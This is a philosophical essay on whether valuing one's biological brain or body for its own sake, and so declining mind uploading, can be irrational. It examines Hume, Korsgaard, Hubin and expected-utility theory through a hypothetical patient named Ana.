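# Valuing One's Biological Body for Its Own Sake: Whether It Can Be Irrational

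## The question and its terms

Mind uploading is a hypothetical technology for reproducing a person's mind in a computer. Philosophers have mostly discussed whether a person would survive it, asking whether the uploaded mind would be conscious and whether it would be the same person or only a copy with that person's memories. But even if the upload would be conscious, would be the same person, and would keep every memory and habit of thought, some people would still refuse because they care about their living brain or body itself. The question here is whether that refusal is irrational.

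The question came up in roughly this form in November 2011 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, in a thread about a new paper by a philosopher. *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (Agar, 2011), which gave the thread its title, argued that uploading is imprudent because of the risk of dying in the process. One commenter set that risk aside and argued that what counts as "you" is a choice, which should be made in whatever way best serves your values. On this view, someone who values the continuance of her thought patterns will probably be happy to upload, and someone who values her biological substrate won't. The commenter compared this difference to a preference between soft drinks: "You're not 'irrational' for picking Coke over Pepsi."

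Another commenter agreed that principles about identity are more like definitions, which a person adopts or doesn't, than like laws of nature, but disagreed about value. "I think it is irrational to attach 'terminal value' to your biological substrate", this commenter wrote, and put paperclips in the same category, because a person's thoughts are useful for almost any goal she might have and her substrate is not. The same commenter also thought that all terminal values are inherently irrational, which makes it hard to see why this one should be worse than the rest. The commenter conceded the point at the end: "At this point I don't have an answer." The replies discussed definitions instead.

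One person saw a matter of taste, and the other sensed a mistake but could not say what it was. Part of the trouble is vocabulary.

A terminal value, also called an "ultimate end" or "final goal", is something a person values for its own sake. Instrumental value is the value a thing has as a means to something else. The LessWrong essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of a man whose sister has pneumonia. He wants to give her penicillin only because he expects it to help her. If he became convinced that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would fight to keep it away from her. He also wants her to live, and that wish does not depend on any further result. But a terminal value can be outweighed. If saving her would somehow drop the Earth into a black hole, he would weep and let her die, though he would still have valued her life for its own sake. Similarly, a woman can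 value her brain for its own sake and still give it up for something she values more.

People are often unsure which of their values are terminal. One test is to ask what they would do if the facts were different, although, according to the essay, such dilemmas can mislead. Suppose someone who refuses to upload became certain that the upload would be conscious, would be her, and would finish everything she has begun. If she would still refuse, at least part of the value she places on her brain is terminal; otherwise, she values it as a means to those things. Agar's reader keeps her brain mainly because losing it might be death, which is an instrumental reason, so his paper is not really a defence of valuing the brain for its own sake.

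The rival value is a person's thought patterns, meaning the organisation of their memories, dispositions and thinking, considered as something that different matter could in principle carry. The nearest notion in philosophy is psychological continuity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, a future being is psychologically connected with you if she has her mental states largely because of those you have now, and continuity is a chain of such connections. A stranger whose mind matched yours by coincidence would therefore have your patterns but no continuity with you. Philosophers who accept the general idea disagree about which causes are sufficient, including whether the kind of copying involved in uploading is. Sydney Shoemaker thought that a person could survive by having their brain's contents copied into another brain, and Peter Unger thought that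 they could not.

Uploading comes in several forms. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) describes a version of destructive uploading in which technicians freeze a brain, examine it layer by layer, record the neurons and their connections, and load the record into a computer model that simulates how neurons behave. This destroys the brain. In gradual replacement, which Chalmers calls gradual uploading, a tiny device attaches itself to one neuron, learns to imitate it, takes its place and moves on to the next. In another version, engineers replace one per cent of the brain with silicon circuits every month for a hundred months. Destructive uploading and gradual replacement both leave no neurons, but the person might stay awake throughout gradual replacement. Chalmers is reasonably confident that she would survive it, but he would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading.

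### Four things a person can mean by her substrate

The biological substrate is the living matter that now carries out a person's mental life, chiefly the brain. The LessWrong commenters disagreed even about this. One insisted that "my body is my mind" and that the brain is only a part of the body, while another guessed that more than 99 per cent of what makes someone a particular person is in the brain. Someone who says she values her substrate could mean any of four things, which would lead her to different choices.

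A person who says she values her biological substrate might mean its particular atoms. Chalmers suspects that nobody holds the corresponding view of survival, on which replacing a single molecule in the brain ends the person. That would be unsurprising, because an organism "must constantly take in new particles" and expel those it can no longer use, as the philosopher Eric Olson writes in a passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animalism* (2014). All of its particles may be replaced several times in its life. If a doctor offered a harmless drug that kept neurons healthy by speeding up the exchange of their molecules, a person attached to her atoms would have a reason to decline it, but anyone who means something else by her substrate should take it.

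More plausibly, she means this brain, the organ that has been alive in her head since before she was born, regardless of which particles make it up. If the rest of her body is failing and surgeons can move her brain into a healthy body whose own brain has died, she should say yes, because the organ she cares about would survive intact.

A person who values this organism, the whole human animal, will see the transplant differently. On the usual account, the surgeons have only moved an organ from one animal to another, and her animal stays behind without a brain. A human organism can also go on living in an irreversible vegetative state, with no psychological continuity, so she still has something to protect when someone who values her brain may see little left. This gives her a reason to want doctors to keep her body alive in that condition, though she may have stronger reasons to want them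 not to. Philosophers who hold that we are organisms disagree about whether an animal stops existing when it dies or lasts as long as its parts stay sufficiently well organised. On the second view, her well-preserved corpse would still be the thing she values.

Or she might care only that living neurons, rather than silicon, carry her mental life, and not mind which neurons they are. The teletransporter, a stock device in philosophy, destroys a body and builds a molecule-for-molecule duplicate out of new matter. As Chalmers points out, teletransportation preserves physical organisation, whereas uploading preserves only functional organisation, in a different substrate. So this person can step into the teletransporter and still refuse to upload. People attached to their atoms, their brain or their organism have a reason to refuse both.

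These people are harder to tell apart when the replacement is gradual. If the new parts were living neurons grown in a laboratory, someone attached to her brain could think that it survives, just as it is natural to say that an old ship survives when its owners change the planks one at a time. Silicon parts make her case harder, because no single replacement seems to end the life of her brain, yet nothing alive is left of it after the last one. The case is simpler for someone who cares about living matter as such, since she knows that she loses a little of it at every step.

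These are all values, which are distinct from theories of what a person is. Animalism, the view that each of us is a human organism, has serious defenders, but someone could accept it and care only about their thoughts, or reject it and still cherish their body.

### Four charges in one word

"Irrational" is at least as ambiguous as "substrate". In *Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip distinguish two broad notions. Structural rationality is coherence among a person's own beliefs, preferences and intentions, while substantive rationality is responding correctly to the reasons there are. Their example of a structural failure is someone who intends to shop for groceries today, believes that to do so she must get on her bike now, and does not intend to get on her bike. We can see that her attitudes are incoherent without knowing whether she needs groceries. But to criticise a man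 for betting his life savings on a horse, we have to consider the horse's chances and what losing the money would mean for him.

The charge of incoherence, then, is normally a charge against a combination of attitudes. Valuing one's brain can be incoherent only in combination with another attitude that conflicts with it. If a person who refuses to upload has never minded that her atoms are replaced over time, that indifference conflicts with valuing those atoms but not with valuing her brain.

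A different charge is that the value depends on a false belief. One LessWrong commenter was astonished that "otherwise skeptical people are happy to ascribe magical properties to their substrate". If a man wants to keep his neurons only because he thinks they contain a soul, and they don't, his attachment rests on an error. But an error need not be irrational. Kiesewetter and Worsnip discuss a well-known case from the philosopher John Broome, in which Lois doesn't know that the fish in front of her contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but it would be harsh to call her irrational for eating it. On the ordinary view in epistemology, a belief is irrational if the believer's evidence doesn't adequately support it, so the charge has to be that the believer in special neurons should have known better. Another commenter doubted that anyone was ascribing magic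 to neurons. Perhaps the two sides merely apply the word "conscious" to a wider and a narrower range of things, like people arguing over whether an electric car can be a muscle car.

The comparison with paperclips suggests a third complaint, that there is no reason to have this end at all. Even if the person's beliefs are faultless and her attitudes fully coherent, the critic says, she is devoted to something not worth her devotion. This is the most ambitious complaint, because it requires that there be reasons for and against ultimate ends. Whether it is a charge of irrationality also depends on how the word is used. Some philosophers, including Broome and T. M. Scanlon, use "rational" only for coherence. They can agree that a person has most reason to give up an end and still decline to call her irrational for keeping it.

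Lastly, people sometimes call a value "irrational" as a rude way of saying that it is odd, like collecting bus tickets. That is a weak criticism of a value, and valuing one's biological body may not even be odd. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 38 per cent accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives teletransportation, and 31 per cent toward the view that the person dies. Opinions about survival are not values, but many of these philosophers evidently think that something important is lost when a perfect duplicate replaces a living body.

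Valuing one's body for its own sake may be irrational in one of these ways but not in others, so the question need not have a single answer. The soft-drink comparison is a good reply to the charge of oddity and a fair one to the charge of incoherence, since a bare preference for Coke conflicts with nothing. It does not answer the charge of false belief. If a man drinks Coke because he thinks it cures colds, his preference is flawed because it rests on a mistake. The comparison also fails to answer the complaint that the end is not worth having, because it assumes that ultimate ends are like tastes in soft drinks, which is the claim in dispute.

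### Ana's choice

Suppose Ana is dying of a brain disease and must choose between an operation and destructive uploading now. If the operation works, she recovers and her brain survives. If it fails, she dies, and by then it will be too late to scan her brain. If she chooses uploading, technicians will freeze her brain, record its structure and start a computer model that has her memories, temperament and plans. The process will destroy her brain. Ana wants the operation. By her "substrate" she means her living brain, not its atoms or brains in general.

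Agar grants that a person with terminal cancer might have little or nothing to lose by uploading. Ana is also terminally ill, but by uploading she would lose the chance that the operation will save her biological brain.

We can't infer Ana's reasons from her choice alone. She might care nothing for neurons but doubt that the upload would be conscious, or that it would be her. In that case she values her brain as a means, and a critic should argue with her about the facts and the odds. Or she might have no such doubts and simply want this brain to go on living. The odds matter in both cases. If the operation is nearly certain to succeed, Ana gives up little by choosing it, and we learn little about how much she values her brain. If the operation is nearly hopeless and the upload is nearly certain to work, she gives up a great deal for a small chance of keeping her brain alive, and her friends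 are then likely to call her irrational.

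## Hume and the requirement to take the means to one's ends

Suppose Ana's friends call her irrational for wanting to keep her brain, though she has made no mistake about the facts. According to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, they would be misusing the word. His *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) contains the best-known argument that what a person values for its own sake can't be contrary to reason. The LessWrong commenter who compared uploading to a choice between soft drinks reached much the same conclusion.

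### Hume's argument

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume argued that reason and passion do not compete for control of a person, because reason alone cannot motivate action. People often talk as if the two did compete, and as if it were virtuous to follow reason. Hume uses "passion" for desires and emotions of every kind, including calm ones.

Hume divides reasoning into demonstration, which concerns the relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and probable reasoning, which draws on experience and concerns causes and effects. Neither moves anyone who doesn't already want something. A merchant adds up his account with someone only because he has some purpose, such as paying what he owes. Learning that one thing causes another makes no difference to what we do if we don't care about either. When a doctor explains to Ana that the scan will destroy her brain, the news affects her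 choice only because she already cares about her brain, or about something that depends on it.

If reason can't make us act, Hume continues, it can't hold us back either. Only an opposing impulse can hold back a desire, and anything that could produce such an impulse could also move us to act when there was no desire to oppose. So when a person seems to master a passion by reason, another passion restrains it. This is why Hume writes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

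He then adds an argument that bears more directly on Ana. A belief represents the world as being a certain way, and it is false if the world isn't that way. Hume thinks a passion represents nothing. His anger no more refers to anything else than his being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a later part of the *Treatise*, he defines reason as "the discovery of truth or falshood". Since passions, choices and actions can't be true or false, they can't agree or conflict with reason.

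Hume's comparison of passions with height goes too far. Anger is usually about something, and Ana's wish is about her brain, whereas being tall is not about anything. But Hume can drop the comparison, because he needs only the claim that desires, unlike beliefs, can't be false. If Ana believes that her brain will survive and it doesn't, her belief was false, but if she wants it to survive and it doesn't, she has lost something she wanted and nobody would call her wish false.

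Hume allows just two ways of calling a passion unreasonable. Someone may have the passion only because she supposes that something exists when it doesn't, or she may choose means that won't achieve her end because she has misjudged causes and effects. Hume imagines a man who makes both errors. The man wrongly thinks that a fruit he sees from a distance will taste good, and then tries to get it in a way that won't work. Strictly speaking, even then only the judgement is unreasonable. Hume says that he stops wanting a fruit once he is convinced that it tastes bad.

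Hume says that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched isn't going against reason, as long as his preference involves no false judgement. He adds that it is no more contrary to reason to prefer what one admits is one's lesser good to one's greater, which fits Ana's case better. Even if Ana agreed that uploading would be better for her, Hume would not call her unreasonable for preferring to keep her brain. To show that her preference is unreasonable on his view, her friends would have to find a false belief behind it, and whether there is one depends on the evidence about brains and uploads.

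### Neither rational nor irrational

The other LessWrong commenter, who objected to valuing one's substrate, said that all terminal values are inherently irrational. Hume concluded instead that they are neither rational nor irrational, just as thirst is neither. Calling an attitude irrational normally implies that the person should correct it. If every terminal value needed correcting, a perfectly rational person would value nothing for its own sake. She would then have no use for means either, and no reason to upload or to refuse. Perhaps the commenter meant only that we don't arrive at our terminal values by reasoning. Hume would agree, but that is hardly a criticism, and it applies equally to wanting one's thoughts to continue and wanting one's neurons to.

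Still, many people feel that the wish to go on thinking is sensible and that an attachment to neurons is sentimental. Hume would explain this by saying that some passions are so calm that we mistake them for conclusions of reason. His examples include "the love of life, and kindness to children". A man who wants his memories to continue may feel no strong emotion about it and conclude that he is simply being reasonable, while he thinks a woman who weeps at the thought of losing her brain is overcome by feeling. Hume would say that both have a passion and that the man's is calmer. This explains how someone could make the mistake, but it doesn't prove that anyone has, since the wish to go on thinking might seem more reasonable because it really is.

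Hume also allowed that we can sometimes criticise what people want. Actions, he says, can be laudable or blameable even though they can't be reasonable or unreasonable. If Ana refuses to upload and leaves a young child without a mother, her friends can call her selfish without contradicting Hume.

### Whether Hume accepted any norm of practical reason

Philosophers now use "Humean" for the view that, in action, reason requires only that we take suitable means to our ends. Hume himself may not have accepted even this requirement. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), Korsgaard reads him as denying that practical reason exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), Jean Hampton and Elijah Millgram also read him as a sceptic about practical reason, but Kieran Setiya has objected to this reading.

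The sceptical reading comes from Hume's argument that passions can't be unreasonable because they represent nothing. If that is right, intentions and actions can't be unreasonable either. Suppose a driver intends to get to Memphis, wrongly believes that the road he is on goes there, and so intends to stay on it. Hume would find fault only with the driver's belief about the road.

*Hume and Humeans on Practical Reason* (Mason 2005) sets out a further argument of Korsgaard's. A rational agent takes the means to her end because she sees that, given the end, she has to. Hume, however, recognises only the necessity that connects causes with effects. So on his account, Ana's desire to keep her brain and her belief that only the operation can save it may cause her to sign the consent form, and an observer may be able to predict that she will. But according to Korsgaard, Hume can't say that Ana was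 guided by the thought that she had to sign.

Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, doubts another part of this interpretation. Korsgaard takes Hume to identify what a person wants most with whatever she actually does, in which case nobody could fail to pursue her ends. Hubin replies that Hume says, in the very passage on unreasonable passions, that we sometimes choose means insufficient for our ends. However, as Mason notes, Hubin thinks that Hume had nothing that deserves to be called a theory of practical rationality.

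Hume's text seems to support the sceptics, since he says that calling a mistaken action unreasonable is "figurative and improper". But Mason thinks we should read Hume's remarks about reason with his opponents in mind. Samuel Clarke held that by reason we perceive unchanging facts about right conduct, and William Wollaston held that actions assert truths or falsehoods. Hume's point that actions don't assert anything is a good reply to Wollaston, but he didn't make it to settle whether someone who ignores the means to his own ends is being irrational.

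John Broome gives an example of someone who intends an end but not the means he knows it requires. A man knows that his hotel is on fire and that he will escape only if he forms the intention to go through the open window. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill, singing happily, until the fire kills him. He has no false beliefs, so Hume must say either that this could not happen or that there is nothing irrational about it, and neither is easy to accept. In ordinary life, people who are depressed, distracted or grieving often know exactly what they must do to achieve their ends and don't do it.

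The driver on the wrong road raises the opposite problem. He has a false belief, though he may have had good evidence for it, but his intentions fit his beliefs and he doesn't seem irrational. So a false belief is neither necessary nor sufficient for irrationality in action.

Broome blames Hume's assumption that reason only discovers truth or falsehood. Korsgaard made a related objection in an earlier paper. As Mason recounts it, Hume's argument starts from the premise that all reasoning concerns either relations of ideas or matters of fact. Anyone who thinks we can also reason about what to pursue will reject that premise, and Korsgaard finds no independent argument for it. If Hume is right about reason, Ana's love for her brain can't be contrary to it. But she can't refute a friend who thinks some ends are not worth having by quoting Hume's definition, because he believes reason does more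 than that definition allows.

### Means–end coherence

The man on the windowsill, like Kiesewetter and Worsnip's shopper who won't get on her bike, has attitudes that don't fit together. A person is means–end incoherent if she intends an end, believes she will achieve it only if she now intends a certain means, but doesn't intend that means.

Each part of this definition excludes cases that aren't incoherent. She must believe that the means is necessary. Someone who intends to go to Alaska and believes that flying would get her there isn't incoherent if she refuses to fly, because she may be planning to go by sea. She must also believe that she needs to *intend* the means. A dentist who knows that pulling a tooth will hurt doesn't have to intend the pain, though she does have to intend to use her instruments. And she must believe that she needs to intend the means now, since a new doctoral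 student can leave the final paperwork until later. Joseph Raz concludes that people may rarely have the opportunity to be incoherent in this way.

Ana has the opportunity if we change her case a little. She has a four-year-old daughter and intends to see her grow up. She also intends to keep her living brain for as long as she can. Her doctors tell her that even a successful operation will give her only two or three more years, because the disease will come back, whereas an upload could run for decades. Ana believes them, and she has no doubt that the upload would be conscious and would be her. She therefore believes that she will see her daughter grow up only if she decides now to be uploaded. She books the operation instead, and goes on making serious plans for her daughter's eighteenth birthday.

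Something is wrong with this combination, but it is hard to say exactly what reason requires of Ana. On a narrow-scope version of the requirement, if she intends an end and believes a means is necessary for it, she must intend the means. Ana intends to see her daughter grow up and believes that she must upload to do so, so the rule requires her to intend to upload, which is what her friends want. But she also intends to keep her brain and believes that she will keep it only if she chooses the operation, so the same rule requires her to choose the operation, and she can't do both.

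Philosophers have a more general worry, which they call bootstrapping, about the narrow version. If a ruler intends to stay in power and believes he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival, the narrow version implies that he ought to intend the murder merely because he intends to stay in power.

Broome and others therefore give the requirement a wide scope, so that it governs the whole combination of attitudes. The ruler must either intend the murder, give up his intention to stay in power, or stop believing that murder is the only way. He can satisfy the requirement by abdicating. Likewise, Ana must either intend to upload, give up her intention to see her daughter grow up, or stop believing that uploading is the only way. If she intends to upload, she must also give up her intention to keep her brain, because it is incoherent to intend two things that one believes can't both happen.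 So she has to give something up, but coherence doesn't determine which of her two ends it should be.

Coherence alone doesn't exclude wishful thinking. Ana could talk herself into believing that the operation will give her another twenty years. Her attitudes would then be coherent, but she would deserve criticism for ignoring what her doctors said. In a similar example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman intends to kill her boss and believes that she must poison the office coffee to do it. If she then intends to poison the coffee, she satisfies one requirement of rationality but does something much worse than being incoherent.

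Suppose Ana believes that the operation won't give her long enough, but thinks there is a very small chance that it will. On one view, she may then choose the operation while still intending to see her daughter grow up; on another, she can only hope or aim to do so. On either view, an all-or-nothing rule about intentions does little to settle how large a chance is worth taking. We need a theory of preference under risk for that.

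The requirement applies to what Ana *intends*, and people want many things that they don't intend to get. Someone can coherently go on wanting a BMW without intending to take the kind of job that would pay for one. So if Ana restores her coherence by deciding to upload for her daughter's sake, she has to stop intending to keep her brain, but she can go on valuing it for its own sake and grieve when she loses it. If she instead decides to keep her brain, she can go on wanting just as much to see her daughter grow up.

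People who love their brains are therefore no easier to charge with incoherence than anyone else. Suppose Ben cares nothing for his neurons and intends his thoughts to outlast them. He believes that to achieve this he must commit to a scan this week, but he won't, because he hates clinics. Ben is means–end incoherent, although the LessWrong critic would approve of his terminal value.

Some philosophers would also tell Ana which intention to drop. According to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Subjective Desire-Based Theory, she ought to do whatever, given her beliefs, would best satisfy her strongest present intrinsic desires taken as a whole. If her desire to watch her daughter grow up is much stronger than her desire to keep her brain, and her other desires don't outweigh the difference, she ought to upload. This theory is more demanding than Hume's, since it implies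 that a person can go wrong by choosing what she wants less. But it doesn't imply that she is wrong to have either desire, and if her desire to keep her brain were the stronger one, it would support the operation.

### Korsgaard and Hubin on whether ends need reasons

Michael Bratman argues that we should care about being coherent because we have a reason to govern ourselves, and a person who intends an end but neglects the means is failing to do so. Raz thinks that incoherence, like blurred vision, is only a sign that someone's capacities are not working well, and that she may have no reason to correct it on a particular occasion. Finlay (2009), in *Against All Reason?*, is sceptical about the norm itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among those who hold that means–end incoherence is impossible, because a person who doesn't intend what she believes necessary doesn't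 really intend the end. If so, Ana had already chosen when she booked the operation, and she only wished to see her daughter grow up, without ever intending it.

Korsgaard goes further and argues that reason could not require us to pursue our ends effectively unless it also required us to have certain ends. If she is right, someone like Ana can't say that reason applies only to means and that her ends are up to her.

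Hubin presents her argument against the Humeans as a dilemma about what a person's ends are. If people's ends are whatever they in fact pursue, they can never fail to pursue them, and a principle that nobody can violate can't guide anybody. Hubin compares such a principle to the king in *The Little Prince* who insists on obedience and gets it by commanding only what will happen anyway. When the little prince asks him to order a sunset, the king checks an almanac and says he will order it for the time the sun is due to set.

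Suppose instead that a person's ends are what she really wants, which may differ from what she does. Perhaps Ana really wants to keep her brain but lets her brothers bully her into the scan. A Humean will say that she acted irrationally, but then he must think that she ought to pursue what she really wants. According to Korsgaard, that principle gives an end authority over her rather than telling her to take the means to it, and a Humean is supposed to do without such principles.

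Korsgaard's own explanation is that to will an end is to commit oneself to bringing it about, and so to give oneself a law. A person who neglects the means then breaks her own law. Korsgaard thinks that willing an end requires regarding it as good in some way. R. Jay Wallace objects that people sometimes pursue ends in which they see no good, and can do so coherently or incoherently. Korsgaard also argues that someone who always let timidity or idleness divert her would have no will of her own and would not really be an agent. Even if that is true, it doesn't explain what is wrong with giving way once.

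Hubin's reply is that the Humean never needed a reason for the ends. He sets out three claims that a Humean might seem to be stuck with:

1. Practical reason endorses things only because they serve an agent's ends.
2. Ends can't give us reasons for the means unless there are reasons for the ends.
3. There is no judging an ultimate end rational or irrational in itself.

Together they imply that practical reason endorses nothing. Hubin accepts the first and third but rejects the second, using an analogy from the philosophy of law.

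Hubin thinks that ultimate ends are like the basic rule of a legal system. A by-law is legally valid because a council passed it under a statute, and the statute is valid because of some more basic law, but this can't go on for ever. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen thought that the most basic law must be valid too, and since he could find nothing to make it valid, he said that lawyers presuppose its validity. H. L. A. Hart thought that Kelsen had misunderstood the problem. For Hart, the basic rule is the test for whether other rules are valid, and it makes no more sense to ask whether the rule itself is legally valid than to ask whether the standard metre bar in Paris is really a metre long. The rule is in force because people accept it, which is a fact about their society. Similarly, Hubin thinks it is a brute fact about Ana's psychology that she values her brain for its own sake. An action's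 being rationally advisable for her consists in its standing in the right relation to such facts, so there is no further question whether her ultimate ends are themselves rationally advisable.

Hubin admits that this makes "rational" a less impressive word than many people want. Calling an action rational in this sense means that it suits the agent's own values, and one can say that without recommending the action. He says he would urge people whose fundamental values are Nazi to act against the reasons they have in this sense.

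This is a good defence of the Humean view against the charge that it defeats itself. It is less impressive as an argument that the view is true, because Korsgaard can deny that reasons are anything like laws. When Ana asks whether to give up her brain or her years with her daughter, she may want to know which matters more, rather than which choice suits the values she happens to have. Hubin can reply that his theory isn't meant to answer that question, and he does allow that we evaluate actions in other ways. But then his theory can't show that her value is beyond criticism, only that the criticism would not be one of irrationality in his sense. He complains, with some justice, that critics beg the question when they insist that any adequate theory of rationality must be able to condemn ultimate ends. Using his theory to prove that no end can be irrational would also beg the question.

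James Dreier tries to support the Humean side with a different argument. In a story by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but won't accept the conclusion. The tortoise also accepts a further premise, that the conclusion must be true if the others are, and still won't draw the conclusion. Dreier imagines someone who has ends but similarly won't take the means to them. We can't help him by giving him the further end of being instrumentally rational, because he won't take the means to that either. So a person must already reason from ends to means before we can give him reasons to do anything, and Dreier concludes that the only ultimate reasons are instrumental ones. The conclusion doesn't follow. Perhaps nobody can respond to reasons without this ability, but that doesn't determine what the reasons are, just as the need to make inferences doesn't determine which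 premises to believe.

Even if Korsgaard's whole argument succeeds, it doesn't show that Ana is irrational. Reason could require us to have some ends without forbidding all others. Kantians usually think the required ends come from morality, and a person could be thoroughly moral and still love her brain for its own sake. To show that Ana is irrational, a critic would need to say which ends reason requires and why this love conflicts with them.

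### Reasons to acquire or lose a value

Hubin thinks that no ultimate end is irrational in itself, but he argues that means–end reasoning can give a person a reason to get rid of one. In his example, Amelia wants for its own sake to have a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother. She knows that the project is hopeless, because it would take so much time and attention that she could achieve nothing else she cares about. But as long as she values the relationship for its own sake, she keeps working at it. She would serve her other ends better if she stopped valuing it, so she has a reason to stop if she can do so without too much sacrifice.

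Ana could end up in the same position. Suppose the surgeons discover that they can't operate, and her brain will die within months whatever anyone does. She knows this, but she can't stop caring about her brain, and she spends her savings and most of her remaining weeks visiting clinics that have nothing to offer. If a pill could remove the attachment, she would have a good reason to take it, because she could then spend the time with her daughter. Hubin is willing to call an end like this "instrumentally irrational", but he means only that the person has a reason to be rid of it. Ana's reason comes from her disease, the price of the clinics and the other things she wants. It would disappear if somebody found a cure, even though the cure wouldn't make her love for her brain any more fitting.

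People can also have reasons of this kind for taking on a new ultimate end. Suppose a retired surveyor finds her days empty and decides that she needs something to care about. She takes up bell-ringing without any great interest in bells, and after a year she loves it for its own sake. She chose the end as a means of filling her life, but it would not have filled her life if it had remained only a means. Someone might come to value his body in the same way. After years of neglecting it, he teaches himself to cherish it because he has noticed that people look after what they cherish. If a clinic later offers to upload him, and he no longer needs to stay fit to go on living, he may still want to keep his body. The value is now terminal, even though he acquired it for the sake of something else. But his original reason didn't show that bodies are worth cherishing for their own sake, since it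 concerned only the effects of cherishing his.

It can even be rational to make oneself irrational. Suppose a criminal wants to sell a recording of Ana's mind, and she knows that he will threaten to burn down her house unless she lets him scan her. She has a drug that would make her so attached to her brain that no threat could make her agree to the scan. If he would find out that she had taken it and see no point in threatening her, she has a good reason to take it. But if he makes the threat anyway, she will let the house burn, even if she considered that far worse than the scan before she took the drug. The benefits of this attachment give her no reason to think that her brain is worth valuing so highly.

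A rich eccentric might offer to pay for Ana's daughter's education if Ana comes to value a paperclip for its own sake. If a pill could give her that value, she would have an excellent reason to take it, but she would have learned nothing in favour of paperclips. Similarly, her friends may be right that she would be happier, or have more options, if she cared less about her neurons, and this may be a reason for her to wish she cared less. But to persuade her that she is *mistaken* to care, they will have to tell her something about neurons, or about what is worth caring for.

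## What expected-utility theory demands of a value for one's body

Ana would rather have the operation than be uploaded, but means–end coherence doesn't determine how small a chance of success is worth taking. Expected-utility theory is the standard account of choices like hers. It measures how much a person wants an outcome by the risks she would take to get it, and under it her preferences count as irrational only when they conflict with one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), this is a minimal account of rationality, which leaves aside whether her desires are appropriate and her beliefs reasonable.

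### The axioms

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out a version of the theory that begins with preferences between lotteries. A lottery is any option that leads to certain outcomes with known probabilities. The operation is a lottery between recovery and death, and an upload that is sure to work is a lottery with only one outcome. Write A ≼ B if a person likes B at least as much as A, A ≺ B if she prefers B, and A ~ B if she is indifferent. Write {pA, (1 − p)B} for a lottery that gives her A with probability p and otherwise B. The axioms are:

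1. **Completeness.** She can compare any two options: either A ≼ B or B ≼ A.
2. **Transitivity.** If A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.
3. **Continuity.** If A ≼ B ≼ C, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between B and a gamble on the other two: {pA, (1 − p)C} ~ B.
4. **Independence.** If A ≼ B, then mixing both with the same third option in the same proportion doesn't reverse her preference: {pA, (1 − p)C} ≼ {pB, (1 − p)C}, for any C and any p.

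Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many basic outcomes and that she has preferences about every lottery we can build from them. We can choose the zero and the unit of the utility scale, as we do with temperature. A person can satisfy the axioms without calculating anything or having heard of utility.

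People rarely know the exact probabilities of the outcomes they face. Ana's surgeon can tell her how often the operation has worked, but she has to judge how far that figure applies to her. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage addressed this problem by starting from preferences between acts whose outcomes depend on how the world turns out. He proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy his axioms chooses as if she had a definite probability for each way the world might be and a utility for each outcome. For example, if Ana would rather bet on the operation's success than on its failure for the same prize, she thinks success more likely.

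These axioms constrain only how a person's preferences among outcomes fit together. The outcomes can be anything, and need not involve brains, thoughts, pleasure or money. Kim, in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, quotes the economist Maurice Allais, who wrote that apart from the condition of consistency, "Ends are completely arbitrary." A man who would risk his life for a particular paperclip can satisfy every axiom, so satisfying them does little to show that what a person values is worth valuing.

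Expected-utility theory also doesn't establish what people have good reason to do. Kiesewetter and Worsnip explain that the philosopher Stephen Darwall treated its principles, along with the requirement to take the means to one's ends, as demands for coherence that imply nothing about reasons.

### Ana's numbers

Ana may go on living in her own brain, go on living as an upload, or die. She is sure that the scan would work and that the upload would be conscious and would be her. Her doctor asks what chance of success would make the operation exactly as attractive to her as the upload, and after some thought she says 40 per cent. If we give death a utility of 0 and life in her own brain a utility of 1, uploaded life must have a utility of 0.4. When the operation's chance of success is p, the expected utilities are:

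- Operation: (p × 1) + ((1 − p) × 0) = p
- Uploading: 0.4

So Ana prefers the operation exactly when its chance of success is greater than 40 per cent. If the chance is 45 per cent, she will turn down a guaranteed upload for an operation that will probably kill her, and this choice doesn't violate any of the axioms.

Suppose that Ben, who cares nothing for his neurons, has the same disease. He gives uploaded life a utility of 1, the same as life in his own brain, so he will choose the upload unless the operation is certain to succeed, in which case he is indifferent. If the operation has a 95 per cent chance of success, Ana will choose it and Ben will choose the upload, and both choices are consistent with the theory.

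Defending Ana's choice by pointing to the figure of 0.4 would be circular, because we got the figure by asking what risks she would take. We also can't use it to show that she loves her brain more than someone else loves his. Utilities put one person's outcomes on a scale, and nothing in the axioms connects her scale with anybody else's. Ana might be delighted to be alive in any form while another patient finds life barely tolerable, and both could give the same answer of 40 per cent. If we had instead given death a utility of 10 and life in her own brain a utility of 60, uploaded life would have a utility of 30, and she would make all the same choices.

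### Valuing one's brain above everything else

Expected-utility theory does rule out one kind of attachment to the body. Suppose Ana thinks uploaded life is far better than death, but would choose an operation with any chance of saving her brain, however slight, over a certain upload. If the operation has no chance of success, it is simply death, and she prefers the upload. If it has one chance in a billion, she prefers the operation. There is therefore no probability of success at which she is indifferent between the two, and the continuity axiom requires one.

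She could keep this policy by changing her mind about uploaded life. If she considers it no better than death, both have a utility of 0, and any chance of success makes the operation the better choice. So the theory allows her to refuse every upload, but not if she also believes that being uploaded would be much better than dying.

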